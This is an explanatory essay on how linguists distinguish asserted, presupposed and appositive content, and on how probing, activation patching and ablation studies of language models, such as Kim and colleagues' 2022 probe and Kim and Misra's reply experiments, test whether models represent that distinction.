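# Do Language Models Internally Distinguish What Is Asserted from What Is Taken for Granted?

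## Asserted and presupposed content, and how to look for the difference inside a model

A presupposition is content that a sentence takes for granted instead of putting forward as its point. Philosophers and linguists have studied this contrast in human speakers for more than a century. It now also matters for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. These models read and write sentences full of presuppositions, but it is harder to establish whether they internally separate what a sentence asserts from what it takes for granted. The answer is relevant to detecting lies from a model's internal activity, since a speaker can mislead through what a sentence takes for granted. It may also help explain why a model sometimes answers a question that has a false premise as if the premise were true.

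The sentence "Dana's brother has stopped stealing laptops" asserts that the brother does not steal laptops now. It takes for granted that he used to steal them and that Dana has a brother. The word "stopped" introduces the first assumption, and the possessive "Dana's brother" introduces the second. Linguists call such words and constructions presupposition triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten kinds, including verbs like "know", clauses with "before", definite descriptions and proper names, and describes the list as a small sample.

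### Negation, questions and replies

Negating the example reverses its assertion: "Dana's brother hasn't stopped stealing laptops" means that he still steals them. The speaker still takes for granted that he stole them in the past. The same is true of the question "Has Dana's brother stopped stealing laptops?", although the speaker no longer commits to anything about the present. Linguists call this survival under negation and questioning "projection", and they use it as the standard test for a presupposition. Ordinary consequences of a sentence do not survive in this way. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies that the knave did something illegal and also that somebody stole the tarts, but "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" implies only that somebody stole them.

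Projection has exceptions. In "He hasn't stopped stealing laptops, because he never stole any", the second half cancels the presupposition that he used to steal them. Without the negation, the presupposition can't be cancelled this way, and "He has stopped stealing laptops, but he never stole any" sounds like a contradiction.

How often presuppositions survive negation depends a good deal on the trigger. In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected 1,279 passages of real English with ten types of trigger and wrote a version of each with the polarity flipped, usually by adding "not". They asked five people per item how likely the presupposed statement was to be true. The majority label stayed the same under negation for 96.0% of the items with temporal adverbs such as "before", 74.8% of those with aspectual verbs such as "stop", and only 31.3% of those with verbs that embed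 a clause. The last figure is low partly because the group included "think" and "say", which nobody expects to presuppose what follows them. In 13.0% of the aspectual pairs, the label changed but the presupposition was not cancelled, because raters endorsed the statement only when the sentence was negative.

The other test uses replies. If someone says "Sam quit smoking" and the answer is "No, he didn't", both speakers still presuppose that Sam smoked, as the linguist Christopher Potts points out in teaching notes. A hearer who wants to challenge that presupposition has to interrupt, typically with "Hey, wait a minute: I didn't know that Sam smoked!" The philosopher Stephen Yablo explains why in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*: "I didn't know that" is a silly response to an assertion, because the speaker made the assertion to inform the hearer. So "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know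 he stole laptops" is a natural reply to the Dana sentence, while "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know he had stopped" is odd.

People only partly follow this textbook pattern. Syrett and Koev (2014) tested these replies using sentences with a side comment between commas. To object to the side comment, participants chose "Hey, wait a minute" 77% of the time and "That's not true" 23%, according to *No, they did not* (Kim, Yu and Ettinger, 2022). To object to the main clause, they chose the two about equally, so "Hey, wait a minute" also works against main points, perhaps as a polite way to disagree. Direct denials distinguish main clauses from side comments better, but not perfectly. In a second experiment, which offered only direct denials, 73.9% of choices targeted the main clause and 26.1% the side comment, so a language model that always aimed "No" at the main point would be more consistent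 than people are.

### Common ground and accommodation

The usual explanation of these patterns starts from common ground, a notion the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed in the 1970s. Common ground is the set of propositions that the parties to a conversation "mutually assume to be taken for granted" (von Fintel 2000). Stalnaker models it as the set of possible worlds compatible with what the parties have agreed so far. An assertion is a proposal to remove some of those worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty and Barney agree that the day will be dry but not yet whether it will be warm enough to swim. When Betty reports a forecast of 24°C, the worlds with a cold afternoon drop out.

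Now suppose that two people already share the knowledge that Dana's brother used to steal laptops. Two kinds of world remain open to them, those in which he still does it and those in which he has given it up. "He has stopped" removes the first kind. The linguist Irene Heim turned this into a rule. Write C for the current set of worlds and C + S for the set after someone utters sentence S. Then C + S contains the worlds in C that are compatible with S, but the operation has a result only if S's presuppositions hold in every world of C. For negation, the rule is

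C + not-S = C − (C + S).

Computing the right-hand side requires first computing C + S, and that step fails unless the presuppositions of S hold. The negated sentence therefore has the same presuppositions as the plain one, so the negation test follows from the definition.

The rule seems too strict at first, since people often say "my brother" to strangers who didn't know they had one, and the conversation continues normally. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) called the process that allows this accommodation. If someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", within certain limits and as long as nobody objects. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. Accommodation also explains why the order of some sentences matters.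 "Fred has children, and all Fred's children are asleep" is fine, but "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" is peculiar, because the first half has already put the children into the common ground and the second half adds nothing.

Hearers accommodate some presuppositions much less readily than others. If someone says "Wilma is pregnant, too" out of the blue, hearers wonder who else is pregnant, but if someone mentions "my brother", they readily accept that the speaker has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on presupposition reports no agreed explanation for this difference.

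Stalnaker also distinguished accepting a proposition from believing it. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, which a person may do for the sake of argument or out of politeness. The distinction applies to language models in a weak form. If a model's reply goes along with a false premise, the reply alone does not show whether the model's internal states represent the premise as true.

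### Backgrounded is not the same as taken for granted

Linguists call the main point of an utterance its at-issue content. Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues developed one precise definition from Craige Roberts's theory that conversations are organised around questions, spoken or implicit. They count content as at issue when the speaker means it to address the question under discussion. Koev's *Notions of At-issueness* defines the required relevance using probabilities. A proposition p is relevant to a question if learning p changes the probability of at least one possible answer q, so that Pr(q | p) ≠ Pr(q). If the question is whether the brother still steals laptops, and a listener thinks the odds are even, "He has stopped" lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to nearly 0.

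Relevance is not quite enough, because how a sentence presents its content also matters. If someone asks what happened after a spacecraft sent back its first pictures, the reply "There was water on Mars, NASA announced" sounds wrong because it puts the answer, that NASA made an announcement, in a parenthetical.

Presuppositions are normally not at issue, and neither are appositives, the side comments between commas that Syrett and Koev used. In Kim and colleagues' example, "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog", a plain "No" denies the adoption but not the interest in French cuisine. That interest is probably news to the hearer, though, and the speaker doesn't present it as something everyone already knew. A speaker who presupposes something does present it as shared, even when relying on accommodation to make it so. Lewis's ordering trick, in which the content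 is stated first, shows the difference. "Dana's brother used to steal laptops, and he has stopped stealing them" reads naturally, but "The nurse likes pasta, and the nurse, who likes pasta, is famous" does not, because the appositive repeats what the hearer has just learned.

| | Asserted content | Presupposition | Appositive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | he does not steal laptops now | he used to steal laptops | the nurse likes French cuisine |
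| Survives negation | no | normally | normally |
| A plain "No" denies it | yes | no | seldom |
| Presented as | new | already shared | usually new, but secondary |

This matters for experiments because appositives are much easier to work with. An appositive has its own words, so a researcher can label each word in the sentence as main point or side comment. That isn't possible for the presupposition "He used to steal laptops" in the Dana sentence, because "stealing laptops" contributes to both the presupposition and the assertion. A result about appositives is therefore a result about backgrounding, and may reveal little about what a sentence takes for granted. Simons and colleagues make a related complaint that linguists built theories of projection for presuppositions and then had trouble extending them to other content that projects.

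The term "at issue" has more than one meaning. In an example from Koev, someone asks why Mary is fundraising for the Walk For Cancer and is told, "She took care of her husband, who had prostate cancer, for almost a year." The appositive "who had prostate cancer" supplies a crucial part of the answer, so it is at issue by the question test. But "No, he didn't" is an awkward way to dispute that he had cancer, so the appositive is not at issue by the reply test. Below, "at issue" refers to the main point that a plain "No" would deny, and this difference matters where a study relies on the question test instead.

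### Probes, patching and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector often thousands of numbers long. In most chatbots, a hidden state depends only on its token and the text before it, so the hidden state at "brother" in the Dana sentence cannot reflect "stopped", which comes later. The token a researcher chooses to examine therefore limits what they can find.

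A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property off hidden states. The simplest kind computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1. Take a toy hidden state with two entries, h = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. Then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73. If the probe's target is "this content is backgrounded", it leans towards yes. For h = (0.5, 2) the sum is −1 and p is about 0.27. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs match the labels on example sentences, and the researcher then measures accuracy on sentences that the probe has not seen.

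High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the labels while using little information from the model. A control task checks for this. The researcher gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, say 1 for "nurse" and 0 for "violinist", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model should not encode them, so the probe's accuracy on this task measures how much it can memorise. A probe that scores 97% on the real task has found something in the hidden states if it scores 60% on the control task, but the 97% means very little if the control score is 95%. A control task does not show whether the real labels coincide with some simpler property, such as standing between two commas.

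Unlike probing, activation patching changes the model's internal activations. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Suppose the inputs are "The nurse, who likes pasta, adopted a dog" and "The nurse likes pasta and adopted a dog", each followed by the start of a reply, "No, he". The measure is the model's score for continuing with "didn't", which disputes the adoption, minus its score for "doesn't", which disputes that the nurse likes pasta. Suppose this difference is 3.0 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. If copying one hidden state from the first run into the second raises the difference from 0.5 to 2.0, the patch has restored (2.0 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5), or 60%, of the gap. That hidden state therefore carries information that affects which clause the reply disputes. The experiment doesn't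 identify that information, because the patch copies the whole vector, including traces of the commas.

Ablation instead removes a direction from the model's hidden states. The researcher takes a vector v of length 1, often a probe's rescaled weights, and replaces each hidden state h with h − (h·v)v. With h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h·v = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and the new hidden state is (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). Its product with v is zero, so a probe that reads along v now gets the same value for every input. If ablation changes the model's replies more than removing a random direction does, the replies depended on v. If the replies stay the same, the model may not use the information, or it may store a second copy elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, provide other directions to test this way.

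### Four standards of evidence

It seems reasonable to require four things before concluding that a model distinguishes asserted from presupposed content. The distinction should be decodable from the model's hidden states, and it should reflect more than word choice, syntax or position. The model should also use the distinction, which should hold across different triggers.

Decoding is the easiest to show, but it is weak evidence on its own. A hidden state retains a lot of information about the sentence it came from, and asserted and backgrounded content differ in many visible ways, so a probe may only be detecting the word "stopped".

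Most of the difficulty lies in ruling out these simpler explanations. Word choice is an unreliable guide because a trigger does not always carry its presupposition. "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" presupposes that Luke was alive, but "I don't know that he is alive" does not, although both contain a negated "know". Word overlap can also mislead. Parrish and colleagues suspected that a system could score well on their corpus by agreeing with any statement that repeated enough of the passage, so they slightly altered 200 of the statements. For example, the passage "Women from both sides of town formed a mothers group" supports "There are two sides of town", and they changed "two" to "three". Every system they tested did worse on the altered items, and the simplest systems' scores fell the most.

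*Hey, wait a minute* (Kim and Misra, 2025) controls for position by comparing "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous" with "The librarian likes pasta and is famous." Both sentences contain the same two phrases in the same order, but only the first puts the pasta in the background. If a model's preference for the fame is equally strong in both, it is a preference for whatever came last. The experiments measure what models write, not their hidden states, but the same pairs would suit a probe. The pairs still differ in syntax, because one sentence uses a relative clause and the other a conjunction. Koev's fundraising example suggests controlling for this by keeping the sentence fixed and changing the question before it. After "Why is Mary fundraising?" the husband's cancer is part of the answer, but after "How did Mary spend last year?" it is an aside. A probe that detects only grammar would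 give the same output both times. However, this control tests whether content is relevant to the question, not whether "No" can deny it.

Patching and ablation test whether the model uses the distinction. A distinction that is present in the hidden states but doesn't affect what the model does would be of little interest. Removing a direction for presupposed content should also have specific effects. It should change which part of a sentence the model disputes when it answers "No", or whether it questions a premise in its reply, without affecting its grammar or general knowledge.

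A probe trained on "stop" should also work on "again", "know" and "the" without further training. Otherwise, it may only be detecting one word. It need not give every trigger the same score, because human judgements vary between triggers and contexts, as the figures from Parrish and colleagues show. A representation that followed this variation would be more convincing than one that marked every trigger alike.

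### Status against truth, and premises against replies

Whether a sentence asserts some content or takes it for granted does not depend on whether the content is true, and all four combinations occur in ordinary text. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" asserts a truth, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" asserts a falsehood. "Visitors know that Canberra is the capital of Australia" presupposes the truth, and "Visitors know that Sydney is the capital of Australia" presupposes the falsehood.

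An experiment can confuse whether a statement is true with whether it is asserted or presupposed, without anyone noticing. If a data set used 100 true statements as its asserted examples and 100 false ones as its presupposed examples, a truth probe, which tells true statements from false ones, would sort them perfectly and look like a detector of presuppositions. If the 200 items were instead spread evenly over the four combinations of true or false and asserted or presupposed, the probe would separate asserted from presupposed examples with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Similarly, a system that flags questions with false premises may only detect that "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" do not belong together. It would then be useful for catching bad questions, but it would contain nothing that marks the premise as a premise.

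A second distinction is between the user's text and the model's own. Suppose a user asks, "Why did Dana's brother stop stealing laptops?" and the model replies, "He stopped because he found a job." Both the question and the reply presuppose the thefts, and the reply also asserts a reason for stopping. Researchers can probe the question to study how the model processes a premise someone else supplied, or probe the reply to study what the model does as it produces a claim. A probe trained on one may not work on the other.

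It is also unclear whether a chatbot asserts anything in its replies. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, see serious arguments on both sides. People use chatbots' outputs as information, and a chatbot will defend a statement when challenged and retract it when shown to be wrong. But it may lack the beliefs and intentions that assertion seems to need, and it may have no stake in its own credibility. Williams and Bayne settle on an intermediate category, proto-assertion. They also discuss an objection based on some theories of assertion, in which a speaker can assert only by keeping track of the common ground. Evidence that a model separates shared from new content would count slightly against that objection. Experimenters can label the main point of a reply without settling whether the reply is an assertion. As with a user's sentence, the main point is what a human reader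 would take a plain "No" to deny.

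## Can a classifier tell side comments from main points?

A small classifier can tell side comments from main points almost perfectly in one kind of sentence. Kim and colleagues trained it in 2022 on the hidden states of six early language models, as part of a study of how such models reply to statements. Their experiment is still the most direct test of the distinction, but all its sentences have the same grammatical structure, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise a relative clause between commas.

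Each sentence follows the pattern of "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog." The subject names an occupation, the relative clause is the side comment and the main clause is the main point. The two verb phrases always take different auxiliary verbs in a short denial, so it is clear which one a reply disputes: "No, he did not" disputes the adoption, and "No, he does not" disputes the interest in French cuisine. Kim and colleagues used six auxiliaries, which give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, and generated ten sentences for each pair, 300 in all. They placed each sentence in dialogue like that in a novel, with "Marco said" before it and "Ellie replied" after it.

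Five of the models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa) learned by filling in missing words, and their hidden state for each word depends on the text on both sides of it. The sixth, DistilGPT2, processes text from left to right, as most chatbots do. All six are small by current standards. The base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while many open models now have tens of billions. None of the six was trained specifically for dialogue.

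Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to label each token as part of the main point, part of the side comment, or neither (such as the words "Marco said"), using the token's hidden state from the model's last layer. The classifier had one hidden layer of 50 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's hidden state and replaces a negative result with zero. The classifier then turns the 50 results into a probability for each class. They trained it on about 8,500 tokens and tested it on about 4,000, and no sentence had tokens in both sets. Accuracy was 99.2% for XLM-RoBERTa, 99.4% for DistilBERT, 99.5% for DistilGPT2, 99.9% for BERT, and 100% for RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa.

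The design does rule out some trivial explanations. Each auxiliary goes with the side comment as often as with the main clause, and the phrases for both come from the same lists. A phrase such as "adopted a rescue dog" therefore has no fixed label, so the probe can't succeed by memorising which words belong to which class. The probe also can't be detecting truth, because the model has no way to know whether a sentence about an unnamed nurse is true.

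### Commas, "who" and word order

A simple rule gets the same result without a language model. It labels everything from "who" to the next comma as side comment and the rest of Marco's sentence as main point. A hidden state normally contains some information about a token's position and the words around it, so the probe could have learned something close to this rule. The rule would work even for DistilGPT2, which processes each token without access to later ones. The model has already processed a comma and "who" when it reaches "has interest", and the second comma when it reaches "adopted".

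One way to check is to train the same classifier on only three facts about each token: its position, the number of commas before it, and whether "who" has occurred yet. Kim and colleagues did not report such a comparison. This classifier would probably also score close to 100%, in which case the high accuracy on hidden states would not be evidence that they encode main points as such.

Besides commas, the probe could have relied on grammatical structure. Earlier research found that models' hidden states contain a good deal of it. In the best-known method, the structural probe, researchers look for a transformation of the hidden states under which the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these probes, too, may pick up heuristic or statistical cues instead of abstract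 structure. But *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that the hidden states of 13 models from four families reflect a difference between finite embedded clauses ("that she left") and infinitival ones ("to leave") that the standard trees miss. If models represent clause types in that much detail, a probe for "inside a relative clause" should be easy to train, whether or not the models represent anything about main points.

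Kim and colleagues conclude only that the models encode a distinction between main-clause and embedded-clause content. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it gives much weaker support to the further claim that the models represent one clause as the point of the sentence.

The experiment also doesn't test presuppositions. For example, Kim and Misra reprint a test sentence about a producer "who has been around for a while" and "is standing next to the tree". The phrase "the tree" presupposes that there is a tree, but it is in the main clause, so the training labels mark it as part of the main point.

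### When the main point is in the embedded clause

To separate a clause's grammatical position from its status as main point or side comment, a researcher needs sentences whose main point is outside the main clause. Simons (2007) describes a common kind in *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition*. Suppose someone asks, "Why isn't Louise coming to our meetings these days?" and the answer is "Henry thinks that she's left town." The embedded clause answers the question, and the main clause, "Henry thinks", only indicates where the information came from and how reliable it is. If the question is instead "What is bothering Henry?", a reply of the same form has its main point in the main clause, because Henry's state of mind is the answer.

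A probe that relies on clause type would get the Louise example wrong. It would label "Henry thinks" as the main point and "she's left town" as secondary, whatever the question was.

As in Koev's fundraising example, the question test and the reply test disagree here. "She's left town" answers the question, but a listener who replies "No he doesn't" denies that Henry thinks she's left, and Simons takes this as evidence that the speaker asserted the main clause. To dispute the embedded clause, Simons's listener says "But she hasn't. I saw her yesterday in the supermarket", which rejects the answer without denying what the speaker said. An experimenter would therefore need to label each clause twice, once for whether it answers the question and once for whether "No" denies it, and train a separate probe for each label.

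Some linguists hold that a verb that indicates the source of a claim occupies a different position in the sentence's structure from the same verb in its ordinary use. If they are right, the two uses of "Henry thinks" differ in grammar, and a probe that told them apart might be detecting only that difference. Simons argues against this view with a thought experiment. Suppose a language had only one structure and one meaning for "Henry believes that Louise was with Bill". A speaker who was asked whom Louise was with, and did not know, could still reply with that sentence. The hearer would notice that Henry's beliefs were not the topic and conclude that the speaker was offering the content of the belief as a possible answer. Ordinary reasoning about conversation produces the second use, so no second structure is needed. Simons adds that recently coined verbs behave in the same way. "She emailed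 me that she'd be late" is a good answer to "Isn't Jane supposed to be here?", although "email" has hardly been a verb long enough to have developed a special grammatical position.

This also happens with verbs that normally presuppose what follows them. When someone asks, "Where was Harriet yesterday?" and hears "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton", the interview is new information and the main point. The speaker vouches for it but does not treat it as something the questioner already knew. A probe that had only learned to associate "discovered" with presupposed content would misclassify the interview as presupposed.

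### Side comments at the end of a sentence

Simons's examples show that grammar and the question test can disagree. Side comments at the end of a sentence show something similar for the reply test, although less clearly. *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status of Appositives* (Syrett and Koev, 2014) discusses examples from the linguist Scott AnderBois and colleagues. After "He took care of his husband, who had prostate cancer", the reply "No, he had lung cancer" sounds acceptable. It sounds much worse after "His husband, who had prostate cancer, was being treated at the Dominican Hospital", where the same relative clause is in the middle of the sentence.

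Syrett and Koev had 38 students read sentences such as "The symphony hired my friend Sophie, who performed a piece by Mozart" and choose between two denials. "No, she didn't" disputes the side comment, and "No, they didn't" disputes the main clause. When the side comment was a relative clause, students chose to dispute it 35.5% of the time if it came at the end of the sentence and 21.1% if it came in the middle. For shorter side comments without a verb, such as "a classical violinist", the figures were 25.0% and 18.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

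Another experiment, using a different measure, found a larger effect. In it, 48 students read short scenarios. One ended with a sentence saying that a dance company had picked Chloe for an audition, with a relative clause adding that she had decided on classical ballet clothes. The students then saw the question "Why?" and chose between an explanation of the company's decision and an explanation of Chloe's clothes. They chose the explanation of the side comment 67.1% of the time when the side comment came at the end of the sentence, but only 29.6% of the time when it came in the middle.

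In one test, however, students had to choose between "That's not true" and "Hey, wait a minute" as an objection to a side comment, and the comment's position made little difference to their choices. Linguists also disagree about why the end of a sentence matters. Göbel's *Final appositives at the right frontier* tests two explanations that could both be right. One is that a final side comment is a nearly independent speech act, and the most recent one when the next person speaks. The other is based on the structure of the discourse and the points where a new sentence can attach to it.

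These results mean that "side comment" should not be a yes-or-no label for a probe. If a probe trained on the nurse sentences gave every relative clause the same score, that would suggest it detects relative clauses rather than side comments. Scores that moved towards "main point" for clauses at the end of a sentence, roughly in line with the human figures, would be better evidence that it detects side comments, though the probe could still be responding to position alone.

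### A crossed design

A decisive experiment would vary grammar and status independently. Simons's observation about "discovered" offers a convenient way to do this, because the same sentence can answer two different questions. For example, "Henry discovered that Louise had left town" can answer either "Why isn't Louise coming to our meetings?" or "Why is Henry in such a bad mood?"

| | Carries the main point | Does not carry the main point |
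|---|---|---|
| Main clause, "Henry discovered" | after the question about Henry's mood | after the question about Louise |
| Embedded clause, "Louise had left town" | after the question about Louise | after the question about Henry's mood |

The two replies have the same words, grammar and order, and the speaker vouches for Louise's departure in both. They differ only in the role her departure plays. Suppose the test set has 100 clauses in each of the four cells. A probe that labels every main clause "main point" and every embedded clause "not main point" gets 200 of the 400 right, or 50%. A probe that tracks the main point could get all 400 right. On the 2022 sentences, the two probes would have had identical scores, because only two of the four cells contained any clauses.

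The question has to come first, because a left-to-right model's hidden states cannot reflect later text. But this order gives the probe another shortcut: a question often shares words with the clause that answers it, so the probe could succeed by detecting the repetition. For example, "Who was Louise with last night?" shares "was" and "with" with "she was with Bill". The questions about Louise's absence and Henry's mood overlap less, although each still names a person who appears in one of the clauses. Half of the questions could name both people, or neither.

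Truth needs a separate control, because people do not ignore false side comments when they judge a sentence. Syrett and Koev showed 60 students sentences such as "Australia, which is a planet, is in the Southern hemisphere" and asked whether they were true. The students reliably answered "true" only when both clauses were true, and nearly all of them rejected the sentence when only the side comment was false. In the denial experiment, by contrast, students had mostly used a plain "No" to deny the main clause. An experiment with real facts would therefore need half of the clauses in every cell to be true and half false.

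Finally, the probe must transfer to other constructions. A probe trained on "discovered" and "thinks" could be tested on relative clauses in the middle and at the end of a sentence, and on conjunctions such as "The nurse likes pasta and adopted a dog", where both clauses belong to the main point. Success would be hard to explain by any one feature of grammar, but failure would be harder to interpret because the question test and the reply test might correspond to different things inside the model.

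### The same models' replies

Kim and colleagues tested whether the six models' replies depended on the main point, though without a crossed design. They first compared the probability each model gave to the dialogue when Ellie's reply opened with "No" and when it opened with "Wait no", keeping the rest of the reply the same. The models always favoured "No", even when the reply disputed the side comment, whereas Syrett and Koev's students mostly preferred "Hey, wait a minute" for disputing side comments.

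This difference from people is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. "No" begins replies far more often than "Wait no". The two openings also differ in length, so Kim and colleagues divided the scores by length. For the five fill-in-the-blank models, they also had to score the whole sentence by predicting its tokens one at a time and adding up the log probabilities, which is not how those models normally work.

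They therefore turned to a more natural test, which fixed the opening and left the model to choose the auxiliary. After "No, he", the model could give a higher probability to "did", which disputes the adoption, or to "does", which disputes the interest in French cuisine. All six models favoured the main clause more often than chance, and BERT and RoBERTa did so almost every time. Syrett and Koev's students chose the main clause 78.9% of the time for relative clauses in this position. Changing the opening to "Wait no" made most models slightly less likely to target the main clause, and the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the six.

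To check whether the models favoured the most recent verb phrase, Kim and colleagues replaced the relative clause with a conjunction, as in "The nurse has interest in French cuisine and adopted a rescue dog." Most models chose the second phrase about half the time, and DistilGPT2 tended to choose the first. BERT and RoBERTa still favoured the second, but much less strongly than they had favoured the main clause in the original sentences. So recency explains some of BERT's and RoBERTa's preference for the main clause, but little or none of the other models' preference.

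Another bias was more serious. Four of the models chose differently depending heavily on which auxiliary went with which clause. The three compressed models, those with "Distil" in their names, strongly favoured whichever clause called for "did" or "does". They seem to have been influenced more by how common the auxiliary was than by which clause it matched. Forms of "do" make up 44% of the auxiliaries in shortened replies of this kind, according to a corpus study that Kim and colleagues cite. BERT and RoBERTa kept to the main clause whatever the auxiliary.

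Even those two were unreliable at identifying which replies make sense. Each sentence contains only two verb phrases to deny, so only two of the six auxiliaries make sense in a reply. Kim and colleagues checked how often a model ranked exactly these two auxiliaries as the most probable. The best models did so for only 20–30% of the sentences.

The models' replies give a good reason not to read too much into the probe's accuracy. The probe scored 100% on both RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa, yet RoBERTa's replies consistently targeted the main clause while DistilRoBERTa's largely followed the auxiliary. Whatever the probe found therefore did not determine how the models replied. The accuracies don't show whether DistilRoBERTa represents the main point but fails to use it, or whether the probe found only clause structure in both models.

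### Replies from larger models

Kim and Misra, who presented their work at the EACL conference in March 2026, returned to the same 300 sentences with newer models and a less restrictive test. A fixed pair such as "he did not" and "he does not" forces the researcher to decide in advance how a reply should sound, and it lets an auxiliary bias distort the result. Their method takes the replies from the model itself. For "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!", it works as follows:

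1. Divide the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. Have the model generate replies to each short sentence separately, and keep the ten most probable replies to each.
3. Recombine the short sentences into the original one.
4. Compare how probable the two sets of replies are as responses to the full sentence.

Call the full sentence U, the replies to the fame a₁ to aₙ, and the replies to the pasta b₁ to bₙ. The model's preference for the second phrase, the fame, is

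preference = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(aᵢ | U) > s(bⱼ | U)], where s(x | U) = log p(x | U) / |x|.

The score s is the log probability of a reply divided by its length in tokens, so that long replies are not at a disadvantage. The bracket counts as 1 if the reply about fame has the higher score and as 0 otherwise. Suppose there are only two replies of each kind, with scores of −1.2 and −1.8 for the replies about fame and −1.5 and −2.0 for those about pasta. The reply at −1.2 scores higher than both pasta replies, and the reply at −1.8 scores higher than only the one at −2.0. The fame reply has the higher score in three of the four comparisons, so the preference is 0.75. With ten replies of each kind, there are 100 comparisons per sentence.

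Kim and Misra applied this to ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to respond to requests. As a control, they ran the same procedure on "The librarian likes pasta and is famous." The short sentences are the same for both constructions, so if replies about fame are easier to predict than replies about pasta, the advantage should appear in the control too. Swapping the two phrases made no significant difference.

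The models favoured replies to the second phrase more strongly when the first was a side comment than when the two were joined by "and". In Kim and Misra's regression, the gap between the constructions is about 14 percentage points. Model size had no notable effect, but the gap is about 11 points wider in instruction-tuned models than in base models, even though the tuning did not specifically target responding to main points. A probe on the base and tuned versions of one model could test whether tuning changes how the model represents the sentence or only how it uses that representation when replying.

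The gap is probably an underestimate, since some replies fit either phrase. "Good for him!" suits a librarian who is famous and, less naturally, one who likes pasta. Comparisons between replies like these push the preference towards 0.5. But the two constructions also differ in grammar, and a model that just favoured replies to main clauses over replies to embedded ones would produce the same gap. Testing side comments at the end of a sentence would help show whether grammar explains the gap, but Kim and Misra left this for future work.

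In a second experiment, the replies began with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute!" The second opening reduced the preference for the main clause, but only in sentences with a side comment. The interaction was statistically reliable but small, at about 6 percentage points, and instruction tuning did not strengthen it. Even after "Hey, wait a minute!", the models generally still favoured replies to the main clause.

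Kim and Misra contrast this with people, for whom they take the opening "Hey, wait a minute" to shift the reply to the side comment. The human data do not quite show that, because Syrett and Koev gave their students the target of the objection and asked them to choose the opening. The students chose "Hey, wait a minute" 77% of the time for side comments and 54.4% of the time for main clauses. These rates imply that if speakers objected to both equally often, 0.77/(0.77 + 0.544), or about 59%, of "Hey, wait a minute" objections would be aimed at side comments. If only 26.1% of objections concerned side comments, as was the case for the students' plain denials, that share would fall to about 33%, and most "Hey, wait a minute" objections would still dispute the main clause. So the models' partial shift may be closer to human behaviour than the contrast suggests. An experiment that gave people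 the opening and asked for the target would settle the question.

### Probes since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a probe for at-issue status in larger models as of December 2026. In a related study, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues asked 13 models for summaries of fixed lengths and tracked which questions about the text each summary could still answer. This measures what a model treats as important in a document, which is related to the document's main points, but it uses the model's output, not its hidden states.

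The closest probe predicts spoken emphasis. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used audiobook recordings in which software had labelled each word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent. They trained probes to predict these labels from the hidden states of text models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Emphasis is loosely related to the distinction between main points and background, because speakers tend to stress new information more than given information. But they also stress content words more than words like "the", and they often put the main accent on the last content word of a phrase whether it is new or given.

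They ran the kind of controls that the 2022 probe lacked. Giving each word its most common label in the training data was right 62.0% of the time. A linear probe on the input layer of Qwen3.8 27B, where each word's vector does not yet reflect its context, reached 62.9%, and the same kind of probe on a later layer reached 66.7%. So the model's processing of context added about four percentage points, and most of the probe's accuracy came from word identity alone. In another control, a more powerful classifier that took whole sentences as input reached 66.6% when each word was represented by a fixed random vector, and at best 68.0% with real hidden states. Without these controls, 68.0% on a three-way task might have been taken as evidence that the models' hidden states encode a lot about emphasis.

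Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also asked Qwen3.8 27B directly which words a speaker would stress. It was right 58.6% of the time without examples and 62.0% with 500 examples, compared with 66.7% for the linear probe. A similar gap could exist for main points, in which case reply tests such as Kim and Misra's would understate what the hidden states contain. That possibility is a reason to run the crossed probe even on models that do poorly on these tests.

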